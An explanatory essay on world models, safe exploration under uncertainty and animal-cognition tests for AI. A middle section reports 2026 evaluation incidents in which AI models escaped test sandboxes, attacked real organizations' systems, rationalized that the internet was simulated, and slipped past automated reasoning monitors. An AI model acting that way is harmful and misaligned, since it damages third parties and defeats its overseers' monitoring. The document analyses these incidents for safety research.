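Meta AI explains that the cost has two components, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a built-in behavioral rule. The critic is trained to predict future intrinsic cost, so the agent can avoid actions whose harm would come after its detailed predictions end.

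Robot B, the delivery robot that avoided the steep path on the first snowy morning, chose its route in much the same way. A cost module for such a robot would need a penalty for damage but nothing specific to snow, because the world model predicts that the robot would fall on the steep path.

The critic helps less with an entirely new danger because it learns from costs the agent has already incurred and may have no relevant examples. The world model then has to predict the damage itself. Adding all the costs into a single total is another weakness, because breaking a built-in rule raises the total but does not forbid the action, and a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh it. LeCun's slides also show a faster mode, in which a policy picks an action directly from the perceived state and consulting the world model is optional. A robot's safety in that mode depends on the habits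 its policy has learned.

### Three ways to decide about a bridge

A world model is rarely certain, so the agent also needs a rule for acting when its predictions disagree. Suppose a delivery robot has a known route worth 5 points. A new bridge would make the trip worth 10. The robot has three models of the bridge and considers them equally likely. Two predict that the bridge will hold, and the third gives it a 10% chance of collapsing, which would cost 100. In the third model, crossing is worth

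0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

The robot could average the models' predictions, judge the bridge by the most pessimistic prediction, or pay a fee of 1 to ask a truthful guide which model is right.

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average the models | (10 + 10 − 1) / 3 = 6.3 | Cross |
| Judge by the worst model | −1, against 5 for the known route | Refuse |
| Ask the guide | (10 + 10 + 5) / 3 − 1 = 7.3 | Cross only if the guide says it is safe |

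Asking is best because the robot crosses the bridge when it is safe and avoids it when it isn't. The advice would be worth any fee below 2. But advice from a guide who called every bridge safe would be worthless, because the robot would pay to do what it was going to do anyway.

A robot that averages would also refuse the bridge if the penalty for a collapse were above 140, so averaging is not reckless in itself. But each of these crossings has a 1 in 30 chance of collapse, and a robot that crossed 30 such bridges would have about a 64% chance of at least one collapse. If a collapse destroys the robot, the value of every later delivery is also lost, so a penalty of 100 may be too low.

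Now suppose a flood has weakened the bridge's foundations and none of the robot's models includes foundations. All three models give the crossing a value of 10, so the average and the worst case are both 10, while asking would bring in only 9 after the fee. Under all three rules, the robot crosses without asking. Background knowledge matters most here because it determines which hazards the robot considers, and no rule for weighing the models can make up for a hazard missing from all of them.

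### Pessimism

Judging an action by the model that predicts the worst outcome is called pessimism. Extreme pessimism paralyses an agent, because for any action, even doing nothing, one can imagine a model in which it is fatal. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and proposes a milder version.

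Their agent ranks its models by probability and keeps the likeliest ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best result in the worst of those models:

maximize over policies π: the minimum, over the models ν it has kept, of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the long-run reward that policy π would earn if model ν were true. Suppose an inspection reduces the probability of the dangerous-bridge model from a third to 4%. With β = 0.95, the other two models cover 96% of the robot's belief, so it discards the dangerous one and crosses. With β = 0.97, it keeps the dangerous model and stays away.

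A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose actions on its behalf. The agent defers when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better than the agent's worst-case estimate, or when that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

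Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for example the collapse of a bridge. Imagine a "doom model" that matches the real world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the doom model predicts everything the agent sees as well as the true model does, so no observation can count against it in favour of the truth. As long as the agent keeps the doom model among those it considers, any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or calls the mentor. The chance that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

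1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the weight the doom model had at the start. If w is 1/100, then β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives −4. With β = 0.9999, the guarantee is 99%.

The designers don't need to list the possible catastrophes or even know how to describe them, because there is a doom model for every event of a broad mathematical kind. In principle, this solves the problem in the bridge example, where no model contained the hazard. But the guarantee requires one of the agent's models to describe the true world, and the only safe way to ensure that is to include an enormous number of models. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could compute the agent's decisions unless the set of models were very simple. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the mentor does, so the mentor has to be trustworthy.

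The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent cautious enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster will also tend to avoid unprecedented successes. Similarly, a rat that refuses all new food misses the food that would be good for it. Still, the agent can improve on its mentor by making better use of familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads earns twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

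### Asking for help

An agent that had to ask a guide at every bridge would not be much use, so it should learn from the answers and ask less often over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when an agent can do this without a disaster while it learns.

In this model, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. Small risks add up, as with the robot's button, so a low average risk is not enough. The total risk the agent adds to the mentor's own must shrink towards zero, and so must the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help. The agent never observes how risky an action was and learns only from what the mentor would have done.

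An artificial agent has no general way to avoid a dangerous mistake it has never made. For example, it might drive along a mountain road with thousands of short sections, some safer on the left and others on the right, in no pattern. Asking a mentor about one section doesn't help the agent with the next. If it rarely asks, it must guess on most sections and will often guess wrong. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and on a long enough road the total makes catastrophe almost certain, even if the mentor would never have caused one.

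Plaut and colleagues then prove that the agent can succeed under two further conditions. One is that the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn from examples. The other, which they call local generalization, is that advice about one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, μ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe, and L is a constant. If two bridges x and x′ are alike, the robot adds little risk by using advice about x′ on x.

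The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but occasionally asks the mentor at random. It always asks before taking an action that the mentor has never recommended in a sufficiently similar situation. This could protect the robot from a hazard missing from all its models. At its first rope bridge, it would ask because the bridge was unlike any it had asked about, even if every model predicted a safe crossing. But it would ask only if its description of the bridge recorded the difference. A concrete bridge with weakened foundations may look like any other from the road, and a learned description can also leave out visible things, as LeWorldModel's did.

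The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If each situation takes n numbers to describe, then over T steps the agent's added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps and n = 1, these formulas give an added risk of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For n = 10, they give about 0.52 and 720,000 questions. These figures show only the trend, because the formulas leave out constants and logarithms. A robot with a camera would normally need far more than ten numbers to describe a situation. Background knowledge could help by supplying a compact description in which bridges that are dangerous for the same reason are represented similarly.

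The 2025 follow-up extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, in worlds where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well in such a world while gradually becoming self-sufficient. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, so in principle an agent can learn safely without background knowledge of its own. The mentor supplies that knowledge instead, and must almost always act safely. Where no such mentor exists, the 2024 paper suggests it may be better to avoid the application.

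### A planner that finds its model's errors

A small error in a world model can do more damage than its size suggests, because a planner looks for the action with the best predicted result. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 shortcuts, every one of which would wreck it, and its model has a 0.1% chance of wrongly predicting a quick, safe trip for each. There is a 63% chance that the model makes this error at least once, and the planner will then choose a shortcut that the model wrongly predicts is safe. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-arm system, compares 800 candidate movements in each round of planning, so a search of this size is realistic.

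In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. The agent found a way to move that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. It survived about 2,090 time steps in the model, close to the maximum, but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, which made the model's errors harder to exploit. After this change, the agent survived about 920 steps in the model and 1,090 in the real game.

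The robot can also be pessimistic and accept a shortcut only when two models both predict that it is safe. If the models make errors independently, the chance that the robot wrongly accepts at least one of the 1,000 shortcuts falls from 63% to about 0.1%. But models that learn from the same data tend to make the same errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. For example, two models trained only on concrete bridges could easily both be wrong about a rope bridge.

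LeCun's agent is exposed to this problem because it searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. If its model fails to predict a certain kind of damage, it will underestimate the cost of actions that cause that damage, and the agent will tend to choose them. A longer search gives the agent more chances to find such actions.

### Misplaced confidence in an unfamiliar situation

An agent can also make mistakes by applying familiar expectations where they no longer hold. Several incidents in 2026 show how this can happen even to an agent with broad general knowledge. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs.

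Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. A later search found a fourth incident. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

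The models differed in how far they recognized this. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Early in the run, it had written in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognize the genuine organizations vouching for its secure connections. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. Presumably its training data contained little or nothing from 2026. A person who found unfamiliar banknotes in the shops after a year at sea would be more likely to think his knowledge was out of date than that the shops were fake.

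An internal research model spent a long time testing whether it was on the real internet, and concluded that it was on a copy of the entire internet. Later it realized that the target it was attacking was real, and stopped. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the record of that run, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

An agent that is unsure whether its target is real can decide what to do without settling the question. If solving the exercise has a value of 10 and harming a real organization has a value of -100, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance that the target is real is below 10%. If the harm has a value of -1,000, the limit is 1%. With values like these, the agent would need very strong evidence that it was in a simulation before attacking, and an unfamiliar date is not strong evidence.

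Asking for help was the obvious remedy, but the tests made it difficult. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person took a turn between the models' steps of reasoning and acting. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The instructions about internet access were also false. Asking was the best rule in the bridge example because the guide told the truth, whereas these models' guide was sincerely mistaken and had told them, in effect, that the bridge was only a drawing.

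### A correct prediction joined to the wrong objective

In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 understood its situation largely correctly. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. It almost never questioned this assumption, and it continued the attack. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It could evidently take permission into account, but pursuing the task did not lead it to check whether it had permission.

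Mythos 5 is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' aims, since the models had apparently mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. Since July, its researchers had edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real and re-run Mythos 5 from the edited points. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked about as readily, and held back only when the evidence was unambiguous.

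A mistaken belief therefore doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. If the belief had been the main cause, weakening it should have made the attacks rarer. The model also responded to several signs that the internet was real by writing that its next step would work either way. That prediction was sound, but it ignored that the harm would depend on whether the internet was real.

The task may also have distorted the model's belief about whether the system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the history of the exercise, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic calls this distortion biased reasoning, and calls the willingness to risk harm to complete a task recklessness. Its analysis of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more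 confident than its internal state. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to carry out a separate investigation.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the figures are a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic also tested new automated monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards. These would have missed the original incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A supervisor that relies on the agent's account of the situation can inherit its mistakes, so a useful supervisor needs to check the situation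 independently.

All these models had ample background knowledge, including what a real attack was, and one had written that such an attack would be wrong. The incidents are therefore good evidence that background knowledge is not enough to prevent dangerous errors, but they do not test LeCun's design. His design separates the world model from the cost, so the goal of finishing a task should influence the agent's predictions less. A search that exploits errors in the world model could still favour plans that only look harmless. The hard-wired cost would apply however strongly the agent pursued its goal, but someone must first specify it.

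*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this part of the design conceals a hard, unsolved problem. The essay accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind machines, but only if someone solves the problem of the intrinsic cost. The 2026 incidents show why specifying that cost is difficult. An engineer can attach a fixed cost to a collision because a sensor can detect one, but no sensor detects whether a computer's owner has agreed to a test. An agent would have to learn to recognize permission from experience, so the hard-wired cost would depend on learned judgements that could be wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

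## Tests of physical understanding taken from animal research

An engineer who relies on an agent's background knowledge needs a way to check that it has any. Surprise scores, which researchers use on tests such as IntPhys 2, measure what a model expects to see, but not whether it can act on that expectation. Psychologists who study animals have worked on testing knowledge through action for more than a century, because animals can only show what they know through behaviour. Their experiments also suit agents trained by reinforcement learning, which move around collecting rewards much as a laboratory animal looks for food.

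### The rule for a transfer test

A bird that gets food out of a tube after a hundred attempts may have learned only which move works. Shanahan and colleagues therefore judge an agent by a transfer test, which it has to pass on the first trial or within a few, and give it almost no credit for doing well on the tasks it trained on.

The test tasks should also look as different as possible from the training tasks. Shanahan and colleagues would rather train an agent on a task that involves hidden objects, then give it a quite different task, a standard experiment from animal research. They would not be convinced by an agent that was trained to find a reward in one style of container and then tested on another style. They do not say how to measure the difference between training and test tasks, so two laboratories could both follow the rule and set tests of very different difficulty.

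Counting only first trials also has a drawback, because the experimenter learns little from a single choice between two options. An agent that guesses will be right half the time, and repeating the task lets it learn the answer. The solution is to give the agent one attempt at each of many different tasks. With ten such tasks, a guessing agent gets nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Ten new tasks take a lot of work to set up in an aviary but almost none in a simulated world.

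### Rooks and the trap-tube

The trap-tube is a transparent tube with a hole, or trap, in the middle. Food lies beside the trap, and the animal has to push it out with a stick without letting it fall in. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, report that only a minority of capuchin monkeys and chimpanzees solved this, even after dozens of trials. Experimenters then turned the tube over so that the trap could no longer catch anything. Successful animals often kept avoiding the trap, and many researchers took this as a sign that they had learned a rule about its appearance. But an animal that understood traps might also avoid a harmless one, because doing so has no disadvantage.

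In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), Amanda Seed, Sabine Tebbich and colleagues devised a better control. Rooks do not normally use tools in the wild. The tube had two traps, and the bird chose which one to pull the food towards. A black disc closed some of the traps at the top or the bottom.

| Design | First trap | Second trap | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
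| A | Disc at the bottom, which catches the food | Disc at the top, which the food slides across | Second |
| B | Disc at the bottom, which catches the food | No disc, so the food drops out below | Second |
| C | Disc at the top | No disc | Second, because bungs block both ends of the tube |
| D | Disc at the top | No disc | First, because the tube rests on the shelf and nothing can drop out |

A bird can master A and B by learning to avoid a disc at the bottom, without knowing anything about falling or solid barriers. C and D have no such disc. They share the same two traps, but the correct choice is reversed between them. A bird that always pulls towards the upper disc gets D right and C wrong, scoring 50%. The Winograd schemas use a similar reversal so that word associations alone don't give the answer.

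Seven of the eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap, taking between 30 and 140 trials, and all seven immediately transferred this from design A to design B or from B to A. They then had 20 trials on each of the two harder designs. One female solved both, and the other six performed at chance on both. Shanahan and colleagues write that "some of the subjects" passed the transfer test, but only one bird did in this experiment.

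Her success was probably not luck. Guessing produces 15 or more correct choices out of 20 about 2% of the time. With 15 as the pass mark, the chance that at least one of seven guessing birds would pass both designs is about 0.3%. However, she may not have understood why food falls. The 2006 paper calls her result suggestive and says she may have worked out an abstract rule instead. The other six birds show why the further tests mattered, because anyone who had stopped after A and B would have reported that seven out of eight rooks understood traps.

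### Removing the physical meaning of a cue

Chimpanzees gave a similar result. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Josep Call and colleagues let eight chimpanzees move the food with their fingers instead of a stick. All eight learned to avoid the trap within 40 to 100 trials, and one passed the equivalents of C and D. These chimpanzees later quickly solved a trap task that differed in size, shape, colour and material. In a group without their experience, all but one failed it in 150 trials. So more than one of the eight had learned something general, though only one passed the hardest test.

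Seed, Hanus and Call describe another way to tell whether a subject is using only a visual cue, which is to keep a cue but remove the physical information. In an experiment they report, children moved a reward through a transparent box with traps in it. Four of eight children aged 2½ solved it, as did all eight aged 3½, and all but one of those who succeeded also passed C and D. Other children got a box whose traps and barriers were hidden by a cover, with stickers marking their positions. The stickers were an equally reliable guide, but no child aged 2½ or 3½ learned to use them in 40 trials, and only half of those aged 6½ did.

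The younger children seem to have solved the transparent box using what they knew about holes and barriers. If they had instead learned which pattern went with success, they should have done nearly as well with the stickers. One weakness of this comparison is that a sticker standing for a trap is a symbol, and small children are bad at symbols. But apes had the same difficulty. Eight of twelve chimpanzees and bonobos learned to pull an unbroken string rather than a broken one to get food, but none succeeded in 100 trials when a lid hid the real strings and had a matching pair on top.

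An experimenter could set the trap-tube for an artificial agent as follows:

1. Train the agent on tasks with holes, ledges and barriers but no tubes.
2. Stop all changes to its weights.
3. Present designs C and D in many layouts, with new colours and proportions, and allow one attempt at each.
4. Train a second agent on a version in which coloured patches mark the correct side but nothing blocks or drops the reward.

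If the second agent learns as easily as one that trains on real traps, both are probably learning to follow patterns. An agent that scores well on C and badly on D prefers one kind of trap.

### Following a hidden object

The other protocol tests object permanence. In its simplest form, an experimenter moves food behind a screen while the animal watches, and the animal passes if it looks behind the screen. But the animal could pass without believing that the food still exists, because it could have learned by trial and error to go where it last saw food.

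Invisible displacement is a harder test, in which the experimenter puts food in one of three opaque cups, then swaps that cup with an empty one. An animal that looks where it last saw the food finds nothing, so it has to work out that the food moved with the cup. Shanahan and colleagues describe four variations that differ in how the cups move, and expect an animal that understands the principle to do well on all of them, even with objects it has never seen.

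An agent can still pass this version by treating the cup as the goal and keeping track of it, without any idea of what is inside. An older version of the test rules this out. The experimenter carries food in a container to a hiding place, leaves the food there, and then shows the animal the empty container, so an agent that follows the container fails.

Dogs did badly on the older version, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, explain that the moving container had distracted the dogs. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. The feature that stops an animal from passing by following the container can therefore also make an animal with the right knowledge fail, so neither version is enough by itself.

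An experimenter can freeze an artificial agent in place while a reward drops behind a wall, then release the agent and see where it goes. In another version, the experimenter shows the agent a reward, then turns out the lights while the reward rolls out of sight. The agent's training should include hidden objects in other settings, but no cups and no rewards that roll behind walls in the dark.

### The Animal-AI arena

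These versions already exist in Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory that researchers in Cambridge, London and Valencia have developed since 2019. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a square arena 40 units wide, in which the agent is a ball one unit across. The agent sees the arena from its own position, as an image of up to 512 by 512 pixels. At each step it can move forwards, move backwards or stay in place, and turn six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. Green and yellow balls give it points, while red balls and red zones take points away and end the attempt. The agent also loses a small part of its score at every step, to imitate the hunger of an animal kept without food before an experiment.

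The standard test has 900 tasks in ten levels of 30 tasks each, with three variants of every task.

| Level | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach rewards in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better of several rewards |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get round, over or through things in the way |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach rewards without touching harmful objects |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Infer where a reward must be, or knock it off a ledge |
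| 6. Generalisation | Do tasks from levels 1–5 in surroundings of a different colour |
| 7. Internal modelling | Do tasks from levels 1–5 while the lights go out at intervals |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find rewards that have gone out of sight |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger number or total size of rewards |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use blocks as tools to get rewards |

During the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition, the organizers kept these tasks secret so that entrants had to prepare their agents for tests they had not seen. More than 60 entrants took part. The two best agents both used modified versions of PPO, a common model-free method, and trained for 70 million and 20 million steps in arenas that their developers had designed.

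Voudouris and colleagues later tested four more agents. The first, Dreamer-v3, learns a world model and trains inside it, much as EASimulus does, and the second used ordinary PPO. Both had trained on one variant of every task, so the test hardly measured transfer for them. The third followed a few hand-written rules, such as heading for any reward it detected, and the fourth moved at random. In the competition's table of 64, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th, the hand-written rules 27th, the random agent 60th and ordinary PPO 61st.

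Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model, ranked two places above an agent that followed a few lines of hand-written instructions. The comparison is a little unfair to Dreamer-v3, because the hand-written agent used sensors that identified each object, while Dreamer-v3 had to work this out from small pictures. Dreamer-v3 was also trained on a simple course that nobody had tuned. Agents trained with PPO came both first and 61st, which suggests that the practice an agent gets, and the care its developers take over it, can matter more than the learning method. A world model learned in the arena is limited by the experience it is learned from, and Dreamer-v3 began with none of the background knowledge that LeCun has in mind.

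### Children in the same arena

For *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues compared agents from the competition with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who played 40 of the arena's tasks, four from each level. The children did significantly better overall than the best agents, but the two winning agents beat them at food retrieval and roughly matched them on preferences. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), a paper on a related environment, gives a slightly different list of the levels on which the agents did at least as well as the children, but that list also includes food retrieval.

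The children had watched only a two-minute introductory video, whereas the winning agents had practised for millions of steps. This fits LeCun's claim about few-trial learning, since the children already had years of experience with walls, ramps and hidden toys. They had probably also played video games, and they could learn from one task to the next, so their scores do not reflect first-trial performance alone.

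The levels on object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning were hard for everyone, including the children. An eight-year-old knows that a ball behind a wall still exists, but the object permanence tasks also require her to remember which wall it was, steer round it and arrive before time runs out. A low score on them is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks object permanence.

### Language models in the arena

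Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture and replied with a short command, such as to turn 90 degrees or go forward 10 units, and could write down its reasoning first. It then received another picture, and so on for up to 30 commands. Each model attempted every task three times, with no special training for the arena.

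The language models completed some tasks on the first two levels and a few on levels 5, 6 and 8. They never did better than the ten best competition agents, and the children were clearly ahead overall. Adding an illustrated worked example to the instructions made no consistent difference on the first three levels, where GPT-4o improved on two and Gemini got worse on two.

Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack physical common sense that children have, but they also list several handicaps the models faced. A model saw nothing while a command was running, so if it turned all the way around, it could miss a reward it had turned past. Models often aimed almost correctly at a reward but passed to one side of it. Children and competition agents could correct their course at every step and were not limited to 30 commands.

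The instructions may have made steering worse by telling the models not to turn by less than 25 degrees. A model 12 degrees off course cannot correct that with one permitted turn, and if it goes straight ahead, it will pass about two units to the side of the centre of a reward ten units away. It could turn 42 degrees one way and 30 degrees back, but the instructions also encouraged one movement at a time, so this would use two of its 30 commands.

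The same instructions gave the models much of the physical knowledge they needed, including that transparent walls are solid, that grey blocks are heavy but movable, and that a reward might be behind the player. A model that still failed may have had the facts but been unable to connect them with the picture in front of it, or to carry out a sensible plan with clumsy controls. Failing to connect the facts with the picture would be a failure of common sense by Brachman and Levesque's definition, but trouble with the controls would be little evidence either way.

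The scores are also rough. Each level has only four tasks, and repeated attempts at the same task add little information because they are likely to turn out alike. A model with a 50% chance of passing each task at a level would fail all four about 6% of the time. All three models are long out of date, so the study is now more useful for its method than as a measure of what language models can do.

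### DARPA's comparison with infants

Other researchers took their tests from studies of young children. DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, which grew out of Gunning's 2018 paper, aimed to build systems that could match an 18-month-old's abilities with objects, places and other agents. The trap-tube test and most of Animal-AI do not cover other agents.

Researchers in the programme built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of cartoon videos that uses the violation-of-expectation method. In 2023 Gala Stojnić, Moira Dillon and colleagues reported that 11-month-olds expected a character to pursue the same object after the object had moved, rather than return to the same place, and to take an efficient route to its goal. Neural networks trained on many videos of similar characters did not reproduce the infants' expectations. This result counts against the idea that watching is enough to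 learn such expectations, though only for models of that size and period.

The programme had more success with movement. It helped to fund a four-legged robot from Jitendra Malik's group at Berkeley, which learned to walk in simulation and could then cross real surfaces it had never encountered, including a slippery one. The robot inferred properties such as friction from how its legs had just responded to commands, and adjusted within a fraction of a second. This is useful on snow, but the robot has to start slipping before it can adjust, so it is more like the toddlers in Teflon-soled shoes than the driver who slows down before the bend.

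### Passing without the ability

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof by responding to slight movements that his owner made without realizing it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz compare him to neural networks that recognize objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people, but fail when someone alters the picture in ways a person cannot see. They attribute the failures to the networks' reliance on surface features such as texture.

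In Animal-AI, the agent with hand-written rules did well on level 7, which is called "internal modelling" because agents are supposed to keep track of the arena while the lights are out. That agent has no model of the arena, but it could presumably keep going in the dark until the lights came back. A level that a few rules can pass does not measure the ability it is named after, even when other agents take it. Running such simple agents first is an easy way to find these levels.

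An agent can also pass by practising on the test itself. Anyone has been able to download the 900 tasks since the competition, so a developer could train an agent on them. Researchers can automatically generate new layouts for a simulated test, which makes it harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. This protection is incomplete because the trap-tube has been famous among psychologists for decades. A language model's training data may include an article explaining how the tube works and which end to use, so the model could choose correctly by recalling it. Designs C and D have also been published. A new apparatus that depends on the same principles would test such a model better than a copy of the old one.

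### Failing despite the ability

In trap-tube experiments, the apparatus itself has caused many failures. When researchers gave twenty chimpanzees a choice between two rakes already positioned, one of which would drag food into a hole, they chose at random in the first ten trials. When the chimpanzees had one rake and could place it themselves, 80% raked from the safe side on their first attempt. This difference is very unlikely to reflect a change in what they knew about holes.

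Language models have a problem similar to the one with the rake. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz give the example of adding 100,100,100 and 999,999. A model reads chunks of text rather than separate digits, and the chunks in the two numbers may not line up. Grouping the digits from right to left, as people do with commas, makes models much more accurate, so part of the failure comes from the form in which they receive the question.

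A lack of motivation can also hide an ability, since a well-fed or frightened animal may not try to get the food. Shanahan and colleagues consider this less of a problem in reinforcement learning, because training makes an agent pursue reward. That is true of the competition agents, but a language model in the arena has only an instruction to collect green and yellow balls. If it stops searching after a few turns, an observer cannot easily tell whether it has lost track of the reward or just stopped pursuing it.

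### Stricter standards for machines

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people often compare animals and machines with an idealized human. He calls this anthropofabulation, the habit of defining an ability by human performance while exaggerating how good that performance is. On his view, a critic who calls a network's success a mere shortcut should first check whether people take shortcuts on the same task.

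*Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* lists, among the problems with the trap-tube test, that adult humans fail some of its critical controls. When students were shown a diagram of a table with a hole that could not catch the food, about four in five still chose the rake on the side without the hole. An ape that made the same choice would have failed. The students clearly knew that things fall into holes only when they pass over them, and chose the safe side because doing so had no disadvantage.

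An observer may reasonably ask for more evidence of an ability from a machine than from a person. Adults show that they understand holes by avoiding them every day, so they don't need a trap-tube test. A machine has no such record, and it can make kinds of mistakes that no person makes. This justifies giving the machine more tests, but it doesn't justify treating the same wrong answer as a slip when a student gives it and as proof of ignorance when a program does. If people had taken the 2024 arena test with one still picture per command and a ban on small turns, they would probably have scored lower too, and the difference from their original scores would have shown how much the controls mattered.

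### Finding the cause of a failure

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recommend habits that animal psychologists learned from mistakes like these. Before concluding that a system has or lacks an ability, researchers should list other explanations for its score, including some that would never apply to a person. They should then design conditions that distinguish between those explanations, and vary the format of the task to see what affects performance.

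Tests in the arena can isolate an ability by pairing each task with one that makes the same demands except for that ability. Suppose an agent reaches a visible reward behind a low wall on 40% of attempts, and a hidden reward at the end of the same route on 36%. Hiding the reward reduces its successes by only a tenth, so its low score on the hidden task is mostly due to trouble with steering. If it reached the hidden reward on only 5% of attempts, steering could not be the main explanation. The agent might have forgotten where the reward went, or it might have stopped expecting to find it anywhere. A third condition with a shorter delay would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

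Mecattaf and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy. They would train language models on simple navigation until they can control the ball well, and only then test them on hidden rewards and tools. This would remove much of the handicap, but the experimenter would have to keep walls, traps and hiding places out of the training. Otherwise a model might learn to find hidden rewards during training, and its success on the tests would no longer be evidence of prior knowledge.

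## Tests of learning speed and of safety on first encounter

The trap-tube and the Animal-AI arena test whether an agent can solve an unfamiliar problem. LeCun's claim is also about how many attempts the agent needs and how much harm it does while learning. Researchers have built separate tests for each.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test of learning speed made up of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and a language model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The game changes only when the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine what the player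 learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to limit the knowledge a player needs to what Spelke and Kinzler called core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and green never means "go". Players can't benefit from recognizing a key, as they could in Dubey and colleagues' original game, but expecting objects to persist still helps them. A machine without that expectation should therefore need more moves.

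The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So its statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all.

### Counting actions

The score compares the agent's actions with those of people playing the game for the first time. Only moves in the game count, so thinking is free. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An agent that finishes the level in a actions scores

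(h / a)²

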